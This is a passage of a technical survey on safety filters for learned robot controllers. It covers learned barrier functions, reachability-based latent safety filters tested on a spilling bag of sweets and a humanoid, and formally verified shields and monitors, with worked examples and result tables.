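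The safety labels are predictions too. If the network misclassifies a hazard as open floor, the barrier learns a positive value there, and the policy can satisfy all three conditions while driving into the hazard. The hazard may also never have appeared in the single front camera's view.

### Barriers that use known motion and measured distance

*Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022) keeps more of the classical setting and learns the barrier as a function of lidar readings. The barrier needs no map and remains usable when obstacles move. To check an action, the controller has to predict the next lidar reading. A simple motion model can do this approximately, because if the robot drives forward 1 m, a point 3 m ahead will be 2 m ahead. The robot had a perfect safety record in environments it had not seen in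 training. However, the proof of safety depends on a valid barrier, and the network is valid only with high probability. The proof also doesn't cover sensor noise or obstacles thin enough to fit between two beams.

A camera image does not shift in such a simple way when the robot moves. Tong, Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions*, predict it with a neural radiance field, a network that learns a three-dimensional scene from images and can render it from a new viewpoint. For each candidate action, a known motion model gives the robot's next position, and the radiance field renders the depth image from there. The barrier is a formula (with the sign reversed to match the convention used here):

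B = smallest depth in the image − 0.1 m

For robots with momentum, the barrier function also subtracts a multiple of the speed. With α = 0.5, ten decisions per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the inequality first fails when the wall is less than 0.3 m away. In simulation, a robot driven straight at a wall from 2.5 m away continued unhindered until it was within 0.25 m, and the filter then brought it to a smooth stop.

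This filter uses depth, not colour, and its motion model is given. Its formula covers only failures that consist of being too close to something, so it excludes the spilled sweets. Tong and colleagues do not consider obstacles in the robot's blind spot.

### Learning from safe demonstrations and past successes

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) needs no examples of failure. It assumes recordings in which the robot is never in a state from which failure is unavoidable, and it treats anything unlike those recordings as unsafe. This avoids the conflict in Zhan and colleagues' labels, because the demonstrator has already kept irrecoverable states out of the recordings.

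The barrier still needs examples of unsafe states, which the method generates. A network learns which actions the demonstrator tends to take in each latent state. The algorithm then picks actions to which this network assigns low probability, predicts the latent state one step later and labels it unsafe. Zhan and colleagues write that the approach requires a perfect dynamics model, but Castañeda and colleagues learn their dynamics model from 64 by 64 images. They restrict the model to a form in which the action enters linearly, which lets the filter find the closest acceptable action in under 5 milliseconds.

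They tested the filter on two simulated robots whose controllers ignore obstacles. One heads straight for a goal in a room seen from above, and the other drives straight ahead in a corridor with four corners, seen from the car. The table shows the share of time in collision (including time outside the room's limits, for the first robot), followed by a measure of how much the filter changed the actions.

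| Filter | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% / 0 | 81.0% / 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% / 109 | 1.6% / 278 |
| Only actions the demonstrator was likely to take, strictest setting | 2.5% / 189 | 8.8% / 751 |
| Only actions on which several dynamics models agree, best setting | 42.9% / 53 | 78.6% / 43 |

The barrier changed the actions much less than the filter in the third row, which had access to the true state. Castañeda and colleagues note that training enforces the conditions only at sampled points, so their filter does not guarantee that the robot stays near the demonstrations. It can also block a safe action just because nobody demonstrated it.

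*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna et al., 2021) treats a state as safe if the agent has completed its task from there before, since it can presumably do so again without violations. A classifier learns to recognise such states from a latent vector of 32 numbers. The agent plans several steps ahead in a learned model and accepts only plans that probably avoid violations and probably end in a state the classifier recognises. It carries out the first action, then plans again. Unlike the in-distribution barrier, LS3 also needs recordings of violations, from which a second classifier learns the constraints.

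On a simulated reaching task, LS3 succeeded in 87% of training episodes and violated the constraint in 10%. An agent that began by imitating demonstrations and then learned with a penalty for violations succeeded in 50% and violated the constraint in 15%. When the robot had to push three blocks without knocking them off a table, LS3 again succeeded more often (65% against 43%) but had more violations (11% against 3%). Wilcox and colleagues explain that the other agent spent less time near the constraint because it completed the task less often. Without the requirement that plans end in the safe set, LS3's violations rose from 10% to 25% on reaching and from 11% to 12% on pushing, and its success fell on both tasks. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around an obstacle, LS3 had more successes and fewer violations than both comparison methods.

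### Later latent barriers

Anand and Kolathaya (2025), in *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, train a barrier and a controller together on frozen DINOv2 features, with a world model like DINO-WM. They label a pendulum safe if it is within 15 degrees of upright and moving slowly, and unsafe if it is beyond 90 degrees or moving fast. They leave the states in between unlabelled, so training can determine where the boundary lies among them, which Zhan and colleagues' labels do not allow. The controller's loss penalises any step that moves the barrier value B towards the unsafe side, which is stricter than letting B shrink gradually.

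The evidence for this method is limited. The tests cover only a pendulum and a simple car with one obstacle, and the method receives the pendulum's angular speed or the car's heading along with the images, so it does not have to infer them. Anand and Kolathaya plot trajectories and the barrier but report no violation rates, and they state that the method has no formal guarantee.

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) provides more numbers, but its latent state encodes a robot arm's joint angles and gripper position instead of images. The planner moves this state towards the goal in small steps. If a step would reduce B too much, the planner shifts the resulting state in the direction that increases B fastest. A separate geometric simulator then checks the finished path for collisions.

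With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans reached the goal without a collision. A planner that used a collision classifier instead achieved 63.6% at the best of 35 settings. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the difference to the classifier's step-like output, which gives the planner little direction.

They also varied how much of B each step had to preserve. When B could not fall at all, 88% of plans avoided collisions but only 56% reached the goal. When each step had to keep 80% of B, 82% avoided collisions and 91% reached the goal, which gave the best overall success. When B only had to stay above zero, 58% avoided collisions and 99% reached the goal.

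A barrier trained for four obstacle positions did better still, at 83.8%. With obstacles of random size and position, success fell to 33.0%, compared with 70.5% for the original classifier-based planner under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh trained the barrier on steps from a planner that ignored obstacles, and with random obstacles the corrected planner often ended up in states where B was already negative. In those states, the inequality requires very little improvement. If B is −0.28 and each step must satisfy B(next) ≥ 0.95·B(now), the next value can be as low as −0.27, still well inside the unsafe region.

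## Safety values learned by reachability inside a world model

A barrier trained on the labels "failed" and "not failed" has to be positive on states that have not failed yet but no longer can avoid it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, removes this conflict by working out which states are recoverable. It starts from a margin function ℓ, which is negative exactly on the failure set, and looks for a safety value function V that satisfies

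V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s under action a. This is the safety Bellman equation. The value of a state is either its own margin or the value of the best state it can reach next, whichever is lower. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, so a good later step can make up for a bad one. Here a minimum takes the place of the sum, and nothing later can make up for a failure. The action that achieves the maximum is the backup policy's action.

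### Backups on a chain of five states

In a simplified version of the car example, the margin is the distance to the wall. The car starts at A, 6 m away. It can brake, which parks it at P, 4 m from the wall, or accelerate, which takes it to B, also 4 m from the wall. At B it is moving too fast to stop, so it passes through C at 2 m and crashes at D, where the margin is −1. Once the car reaches P or D, it stays there.

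A backup computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. With V(D) = −1 and V(P) = 4, working backwards gives

V(C) = min{2, V(D)} = min{2, −1} = −1

V(B) = min{4, V(C)} = min{4, −1} = −1

V(A) = min{6, max{V(B), V(P)}} = min{6, max{−1, 4}} = 4

B and P have the same margin ℓ, but only P has a positive value V. A filter that checks V would therefore block acceleration at A, while a filter that checks ℓ would treat the two actions the same.

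The values of P and D came from common sense, because the equation alone does not determine them. For the parked car it reads V(P) = min{4, V(P)}, which is true for 4 but also for −10. A learning algorithm whose first guess was −10 would never correct it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives the general reason: the equation is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not bring different guesses closer together. Fisac and colleagues solved this in 2019 by adding a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

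V(s) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

With γ = 0.9, a guess of −10 for the parked car becomes 0.1·4 + 0.9·(−10) = −8.6 after one update and −7.34 after two. Each update shrinks the error by a tenth, so the estimate approaches 4, the only value the update leaves unchanged. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this shrinking of the error lets temporal-difference learning, which adjusts its estimates after each sampled step, converge to a unique value function.

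The discount has a price, as the same chain shows.

| State | Margin | V, no discount | V, γ = 0.99 | V, γ = 0.9 | V, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4.02 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | −1 | −0.92 | −0.23 | 0.48 |
| C | 2 | −1 | −0.97 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| D (crashed) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| P (parked) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At γ = 0.8 the value of B is positive, even though the car is certain to crash from there. Discounting mixes in the current margin, which is never lower than the minimum, so it can only make a state look safer than it is. We can interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, so a low γ gives little weight to a crash several steps away. As γ approaches 1, the discounted values approach the undiscounted ones.

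### Training the value function on imagined states

For a few state variables, a computer can solve the equation on a grid. A latent state with hundreds of numbers is far too large for that. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore train neural networks on the discounted equation, with the world model in place of f and the failure classifier in place of ℓ:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

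The expectation E averages over the next latent states z′ that a stochastic world model might predict. As in Zhan and colleagues' barrier method, this average can look safe even when one of the possible outcomes is unsafe. The paper points out that a designer could instead use the worst of several sampled predictions, which would be more cautious.

Two networks, a critic and an actor, learn together. The critic estimates the safety value of taking an action, and the actor, which becomes the backup policy, learns to choose the action with the highest value. They train only on episodes imagined by the world model, so training adds no real spills to those already in the recordings. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded image, because a latent state picked at random may not correspond to anything in the world model's training data. In the paper's car experiment, episodes end after 25 steps,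 before the predictions become too inaccurate.

At run time, the filter accepts a proposed action if the predicted next latent state has a value above a threshold ε. In theory ε could be zero, but the researchers set it to 0.4 in simulated manipulation and 0.3 on the real arm to allow for numerical errors and delays.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* notes that a filter can distinguish situations only by the information the encoder keeps. Even a perfectly trained value function would therefore protect the robot only from dangers that the world model's representation captures.

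### A car with a known answer

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy first chose a problem small enough to solve on a grid, so that they could check the learned values. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s, can only steer, and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The world model learned from 2,000 trajectories of random steering. It received 128 by 128 images and the car's heading, so it did not have to infer the heading.

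The image-based filter had an F1 score of 0.984 against the grid solution. (F1 is high only if the filter accepts most of the safe states and few of the others.) A filter trained in the same way on the true position and the true failure set scored 0.987. The image-based filter wrongly accepted 0.3% of all states and wrongly rejected 2.1%, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for the filter trained on the true state. The researchers also started the car in 250 states from which the exact controller avoids the obstacle. The image-based backup policy avoided it from 240 of them, and the policy trained on the true state avoided it from 246.

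In another test, the world model's training data contained only left turns and straight driving. The resulting filter treated states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. This error was cautious only because the data lacked a way to escape. If the data had lacked a kind of failure instead, the filter would not have learned to avoid it.

### Lifting a block without toppling its neighbours

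The second test was the simulated arm that lifts a green block from between two red ones. The researchers trained its task policy with DreamerV3, using a penalty for toppling a red block, and tried several weights for the penalty and the rewards. They then added either their own filter or one based on SQRL, a method from the constrained-MDP tradition. SQRL's critic learns the discounted probability of a violation, and the filter intervenes when that risk exceeds a threshold. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier. The table shows the results of 50 runs per method.

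| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL filter, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL filter, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reachability filter toppled blocks in only one run fewer than the stricter SQRL filter, so its advantage over that filter is in finishing the task. SQRL was extremely sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold prevented three more violations in 50 runs but stopped the arm from lifting the block in 33 more runs. Even with the best method, one run in five ended in failure, and the tests took place in a simulator that also supplied the labels.

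### The bag of sweets

On the real arm, the researchers tested the filter with a person steering and with two policies learned from demonstrations. They made one policy unsafe on purpose. Its demonstrators lifted the bag by the closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside, so the policy learned a motion that spills an unsealed bag. It spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a reduction of 63.6%, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The good policy, which gripped the bag in the middle, dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

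A person steering the arm could still move the bag from side to side by its closed end, though the filter slowed the motion. When the person pulled the closed end up sharply, the filter stopped the lift.

The filter was trained only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table, but it also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the vision model recognised the new bags well enough but the transition model could not predict how they would move. One response is to use uncertainty-aware filters, which also treat unfamiliar predictions as dangerous.

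### Why a switching filter stalls

A robot's action has several components, such as moving up, moving sideways and turning the gripper. Even if only the upward part is dangerous, a switching filter replaces the whole action with one from the backup policy, which does not account for the task. Once the safety value has recovered, the task policy often proposes the same lift again, and the arm makes no progress.

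A barrier filter can keep the harmless components, and a safety value function already has the property it needs. Since V(s) is a minimum, it cannot exceed the value of the best next state, so some action always keeps V from falling. Wherever V is positive, that action satisfies the barrier inequality for any α below 1. Nakamura and colleagues use this in LatentCBF, which picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

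Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α·(V(z) − ε)

Q(z, a) is the critic's value for taking action a in latent state z. If V(z) is 0.45, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85, the action needs a value of at least 0.05 + 0.85·(0.45 − 0.05) = 0.39. A switching filter with the same ε would accept any action with a value of at least 0.05.

This rule barely helps with the value functions of earlier latent filters. Those filters use a step-like classifier margin, which makes V nearly constant wherever the robot can still recover, so all candidate actions score about the same until it is too late for a gentle correction.

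### A limit on how fast the margin can change

The remedy is a margin function that falls gradually towards the failure set. The argument for it uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Let L_ℓ, L_V and L_f be the constants of the margin, the discounted value and the dynamics. Take two states a distance d apart. If the margin determines the minimum in the Bellman equation, their values differ by at most L_ℓ·d. If the future determines it, the next states are at most L_f·d apart, so the values differ by at most

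(1 − γ)·L_ℓ·d + γ·L_V·L_f·d

Since L_V is the smallest constant that works, it can be no larger than the greater of the two bounds. Solving for it gives

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ·L_f) }, provided γ·L_f < 1.

For γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, the second term is 0.1/0.055, or about 1.8, so the value function can be at most about 1.8 times as steep as the margin function.

The theorem shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value function, but not that a steep margin always produces a steep one. A numerical example with the car provides the evidence that a steep margin can have this effect. The theorem's condition is also hard to meet. With γ = 0.995, as in the experiments, L_f must be below about 1.005, so the distance between any two states can grow by at most about half a percent per step. Contact between objects easily breaks this limit. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge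 that their assumptions aren't guaranteed to hold in a learned latent space, and they treat the bound as motivation for the method.

To train the smoother margin, they borrow a loss from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator:

L = λ₁·(average ℓ on failures − average ℓ on safe states) + λ₂·average of (‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β)² + λ₃·(sign loss)

The first term pushes the scores of safe and failed states apart. The second, the gradient penalty, picks points ẑ on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and pulls the slope of ℓ there towards a small number β, 0.1 in simulation and 0.02 on the robot. Adding a constant to ℓ would change neither term, so the sign loss, a version of the earlier classifier loss, keeps the zero of ℓ at the edge of the failure set. The method needs only "safe" and "failed" labels. It adds a gradual slope across latent space, where distance need not match physical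 closeness to a spill.

### Practice on the task policy's own actions

The critic's second weakness is that it is normally trained on the backup policy's actions. A backup policy that keeps sweets in a bag may never grasp the bag, so the critic may learn very little about grasping and lifting, yet a barrier filter uses the critic to score these actions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use the task policy in about half of the imagined episodes and the backup policy in the rest.

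One test of this effect used a fixed, unsafe diagonal lift. The switching filter allowed almost no movement, while LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and let the arm slide the bag along the table. Without the mixed data, the barrier filter produced erratic motions and spilled in 20% of trials.

### LatentCBF in simulation and on the arm

The simulated test used a car with two obstacles and a task policy that avoided collisions in 41 of 100 runs. The gradient penalty reduced the largest one-step jump in the margin from an average of 1.2 to 0.17, and the margin function still classified failures about as well. The table shows how much each filter changed the steering when it intervened (the steering range is −2 to 2) and how many runs had no collisions.

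| Filter | Change, classifier margin | Safe runs | Change, smooth margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.5 ± 1.1 | 97% | 2.0 ± 1.3 | 100% |
| Barrier | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 97% | 1.1 ± 0.9 | 100% |

The paper's headline result is a 45% reduction in the average correction, from 2.0 to 1.1. Part of that reduction comes from the choice of baseline, a switching filter that the smooth margin had made more abrupt. Compared with the switching filter using the ordinary classifier, the reduction is 27%. The smooth margin also made α useful as a control. Lowering α from 0.95 to 0.7 raised the average correction from 1.1 to 1.3, but the same change had no effect with the classifier margin.

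Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials on the real arm from each of three starting positions. The task policy always spilled from the first position, never spilled from the second, and sometimes chose a safe grasp from the third. Each table cell gives the percentages of spills, stalls and successful lifts.

| Filter | Start 1 | Start 2 | Start 3 | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 85 / 0 / 15 | 62 / 0 / 38 |
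| Switching, smooth margin | 0 / 90 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 85 / 15 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| LatentCBF | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 60 / 40 | 0 / 20 / 80 |

The switching filter ended the spills but did not change the overall success rate, because the arm mostly stalled instead. The same happened with the barrier filter that used the classifier margin, which supports the claim that gentle filtering works because of the smooth margin. LatentCBF's gain comes mostly from the first starting position, where success went from 0% to 100%. From the third position, the arm still stalled in 60% of trials, because LatentCBF's corrections sometimes led it into situations missing from the task policy's demonstrations. The overall success rate of 80% therefore depends on the mix of starting positions. No spills in 60 trials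 is also compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

The rule has no simple solution for a learned critic, so finding the closest acceptable action takes a search. LatentCBF scores 7,600 candidate actions at every step, nearly half of them blends of the task policy's and the backup policy's proposals. It can score this many only because the critic scores each action directly, without the world model having to predict the outcome first.

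| Candidate actions | Critic alone | World model first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 ms | 40.7 ms |
| 30 | 0.32 ms | 114.6 ms |
| 50 | 1.85 ms | out of memory |
| 3,800 | 3.96 ms | out of memory |
| 7,600 | 9.60 ms | out of memory |

The earlier bag filter made 15 decisions per second, or one every 67 ms, which would not leave enough time to predict the outcomes of even 30 actions.

### Constraints set by a picture

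All of these filters use a fixed definition of failure, and changing it requires retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user give the robot an image of what to avoid. The margin becomes the negative similarity between the current latent state and the image's latent state, and the critic receives the image's latent state as an additional input. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one. Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set the similarity threshold for failure.

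On the simulated car, a filter that used raw similarity between latent states accepted 48% of the truly unsafe states. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train an extra network to make similarity reflect distance between the car's positions, which reduced the figure to 8%. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle accepted 4%. The backup policies stayed safe from about the same share of recoverable starting states, 92% with AnySafe and 91% with the fixed filter.

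The researchers compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for one forbidden region, on a real robot arm that sweeps chocolates across a table. When the picture showed a place between two of those regions, only AnySafe detected the danger. However, the picture has to show something that appeared in the world model's training data, and the similarity network needs the objects' positions as labels, which take more work to provide than yes-or-no labels.

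### Constraints set in words

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* replaces the picture with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The critic takes features from a large pre-trained robot policy that processes the sentence, camera images and arm position together. The table gives results over 50 simulated scenes for the filter that handles all constraints, with images and with the true state.

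| Task and measure | No filter | Images | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 80% | 82% |
| Stacking three blocks: success | 0% | 52% | 48% |

In the block-moving task, the filter given the true state allowed as many collisions as the filter given images, so better vision alone would not fix the problem. Table wiping almost stopped under either filter.

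The researchers also tested whether the filter avoids only the object named in the sentence or avoids every object. When the controller approached an object that the sentence did not mention, the arm touched it in 74% of runs. When it approached the named object, the arm touched it in 26%. For objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 60% and 52%, a much smaller difference.

The paper also tested eleven vision-language models on detecting failures, using 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. The best overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures, and five models classified nearly every image as safe. The filters above therefore learned from distances measured by the simulator.

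### One filter for several robots

A gripper movement that is safe for one robot's arm can drive the elbow of a different robot's arm into an obstacle. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one critic and one backup policy for several two-armed robots. Its latent state has a separate vector for each moving part of the robot, describing that part's position, speed and relation to the surroundings, so the same networks can handle arms with different numbers of joints. The system uses depth cameras as well as colour images.

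The filter was trained on four simulated robots at a time and tested on those four and a fifth, across five tasks with an obstacle in the way. Collisions fell from 64.1% of episodes without a filter to 39.8% on the training robots and 49.8% on the new one. Task success also fell, from 32.2% to 23.7% on the training robots and 29.4% on the new one. Filters trained on a single robot had collisions in 54.4% of episodes on other robots, so variety in training seems to help, though results varied by about eight points between training runs. Transfer failed on the Piper robot, where collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0% when training had left it out.

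The discount factor γ was 0.9, at 25 decisions per second. If γ is interpreted as the chance that an episode continues after each step, the critic's average horizon is ten steps, or 0.4 seconds. Each decision took 73 ms to compute, which is too slow for a real robot with the same hardware to make 25 decisions per second.

### A walking humanoid

Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, put a switching filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall. The filter changes only the commanded walking speed and turning rate, so its action is just three numbers, and the robot's existing walking controller still controls the joints. Unlike the bag filter, it learned by acting in a simulator. A world model was optional, and was used only to predict one step ahead before the check.

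Li compared a colour camera, lidar and both together, first in simulation and then on the real robot in ten fixed layouts with a bin in its path. After the first real trials, Li fine-tuned the filters on 157 recorded walks. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

| Filter | Simulation | Real robot, before fine-tuning | Real robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 100% | 100% |
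| Camera | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Camera with world model | 27% | 80% | 40% |
| Lidar | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Lidar with world model | 23% | 20% | 10% |
| Camera and lidar | 18% | 20% | 10% |
| Camera and lidar with world model | 19% | 20% | 10% |

Each real-world figure comes from ten runs, so a single collision changes it by ten percentage points. The gap between camera and lidar is larger than that, and it was wider in the real laboratory than in simulation. Lidar measures the distance to the bin directly, whereas the camera filter has to infer it from images that look different in the laboratory. The world model made little difference with any combination of sensors.

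## Shields built from a symbolic model and a vision system

Latent safety filters learn from labelled images which actions lead to failure. For a classical shield, an engineer writes a model, and a computer uses it to work out which actions lead to failure before the agent starts acting. The model describes positions and speeds, not pixels, so a camera-based agent also needs a vision system that turns each image into a state of the model.

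### From a safety property to a table of allowed actions

The engineer starts with a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "the car never hits the wall". Any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of driving can prove it false.

The engineer then builds a model with a finite number of abstract states, which contain only what matters for the property. In the drone example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the model can omit the temperature and the delivery address. It can therefore be small enough to solve exactly even when the full task is too large.

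Next, an algorithm solves the model as a game between the agent and the environment. It marks the unsafe states as dangerous, then works backwards. It also marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state. The algorithm stops when it finds no new dangerous states. For each remaining state, the shield stores the actions that cannot lead to a dangerous state.

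A small version of the car-and-wall problem can be solved by hand. The car is 1 to 4 cells from the wall and moves at 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step it brakes (speed falls by 1), coasts or accelerates (speed rises by 1), then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if the distance reaches zero.

In the first round, the algorithm finds the states in which the car crashes immediately even if it brakes. At distance 1 and speed 2, for example, the car slows to speed 1 and hits the wall. In the second round, the algorithm adds distance 3 at speed 3, because braking from there leads to distance 1 at speed 2. The third round adds nothing. From distance 4 at speed 3, braking leads to distance 2 at speed 2, where the car can still stop.

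| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | dangerous (round 1) | dangerous (round 1) |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | dangerous (round 1) |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | dangerous (round 2) |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | safe |

At distance 4 and speed 2, the shield allows braking and coasting but not accelerating, which would lead to distance 1 at speed 3. At distance 3 and speed 2, it allows only braking.

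### When the brakes sometimes fail

Suppose that each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the speed unchanged. A hostile environment could make the brakes fail every time, so the game would count every moving car as dangerous. A probabilistic shield instead computes the lowest crash probability x that the car can still achieve from each distance and speed. At speed 1, one successful attempt stops the car, so

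x(1, 1) = 0.1, x(2, 1) = 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, x(3, 1) = 0.001

x(2, 2) = 0.9 · x(1, 1) + 0.1 · 1 = 0.19

At distance 4 and speed 1, coasting leads to a state with a 0.1% crash risk, and accelerating leads to one with a 19% risk. A shield with a 5% threshold allows coasting and blocks accelerating. The shield for reliable brakes would have allowed both.

The threshold applies to each action rather than to the whole episode. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that if every action meets a threshold λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, perceives its state perfectly and has at least one allowed action in every state it reaches. For λ = 0.05 and 20 steps, the bound is 64%, so a threshold that seems strict for one action may give only a weak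 guarantee over an episode.

### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A pre-shield restricts the agent's choice in advance, so it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. A post-shield corrects the choice afterwards and works with any algorithm, but it can disrupt learning if the algorithm credits the reward to the action the agent proposed instead of the one the shield carried out.

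Engineers long had to connect shields to learning software by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents Tempestpy, a Python library that computes both kinds of shield and attaches them to standard training environments. If every action exceeds the risk threshold, its pre-shield allows the least risky ones. A companion library, MiniGridSafe, generates the formal model for grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. On a slippery path beside lava, agents with shields had few accidents, while an agent without one kept falling in throughout training.

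For other environments, the user must write a function that translates the agent's observation into the abstract state. This is easy when the observation contains coordinates. When the observation is a camera image, the vision system is the translation function. Pranger and Könighofer tested only in grid worlds, without images, and the software currently handles only small state spaces.

The shield's guarantee therefore holds only if the model covers everything that can happen, with correct probabilities if the shield uses them, and the translation gives the correct abstract state at every step. A single wrong reading can cause a crash, as when the camera in the earlier example overestimated the distance to the wall.

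### An object detector with a formally verified monitor

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) combines such a shield with a vision system. An object detector finds the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and a monitor uses these positions to allow or block each action. The policy, trained with the standard algorithm PPO, still receives the whole image, so it can learn about objects that affect only the reward. The detector doesn't need to recognise those objects.

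The detector needs very little labelled data. Hunt and colleagues took one picture of each relevant object and one of the background, then generated training images by pasting the objects onto the background at random positions and angles. They trained a small network on these images to mark the pixel at the centre of each object.

The monitor comes from a proof. The researchers describe the motion and the permitted actions in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that make decisions in steps but move continuously. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, then checks that any controller obeying the description stays safe. For a robot approaching a fixed obstacle, the monitor permits an acceleration a if

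2B·(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)·(aT² + 2Tv)

where d is the measured distance, v the speed, B the strongest braking and T the time between decisions. The term ε allows for detection errors. If the positions of robot and obstacle are each wrong by up to ε/2, the distance is wrong by up to ε.

For the car at 10 m and 8 m/s, with B = 4 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the right side is 96 if the car coasts and the left side is at most 80, so the monitor blocks coasting. With perfect detection (ε = 0), it permits braking at a little over 1.9 m/s². With ε = 1 m, the car has to brake at about 2.9 m/s², the same as if the monitor required a metre of spare braking distance.

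When the monitor refuses an action, the system picks one of the permitted actions at random. Hunt and colleagues chose this over a fixed replacement because an agent could not tell an unsafe action from its fixed substitute, so it would have no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. A random substitute makes the outcome less predictable, which should discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions.

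They prove that the agent stays safe at every step, including during training. They also prove that if the learning algorithm would otherwise find the policy with the highest reward, it will find the best safe policy with the monitor in place. Safety rests on four assumptions:

- Every position the detector reports is within ε of the true position.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and safe actions never lead to a state without a safe action.
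- The model of the environment includes every motion that can occur.
- The model of the agent includes everything its actions can do.

The assumption about the detector is demanding because it has to hold for every object in every frame, although Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild. The detector assumption allows for small errors in position but not for missed objects. The detector reports an object only where its score reaches 0.5, so the monitor's check leaves out an obstacle that scores 0.49, whatever the value of ε.

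### Four tasks without a violation

The researchers compared their system with PPO alone on four simulated tasks:

- **XO:** the agent collects X symbols and avoids O symbols. The detector locates the agent and the Os, so the policy has to learn about the Xs from pixels.
- **Cruise control:** a vehicle follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- **Goal finding:** the agent has to reach a goal among obstacles, as in Safety Gym, but a collision ends the episode.
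- **Pointmesses:** the agent earns reward by cleaning up messes. Hitting an obstacle replaces it with new messes, so the agent can earn more by crashing and then cleaning up.

The table gives medians over at least four runs. Unsafe actions are totals for the whole of training.

| Task | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
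| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The monitor prevented every violation from the start of training and barely reduced reward. On cruise control it helped, since the agent no longer had to learn by crashing. On goal finding and pointmesses, the agents with and without the monitor both struggled to learn the task, so their similar rewards are weaker evidence that the monitor doesn't hurt performance.

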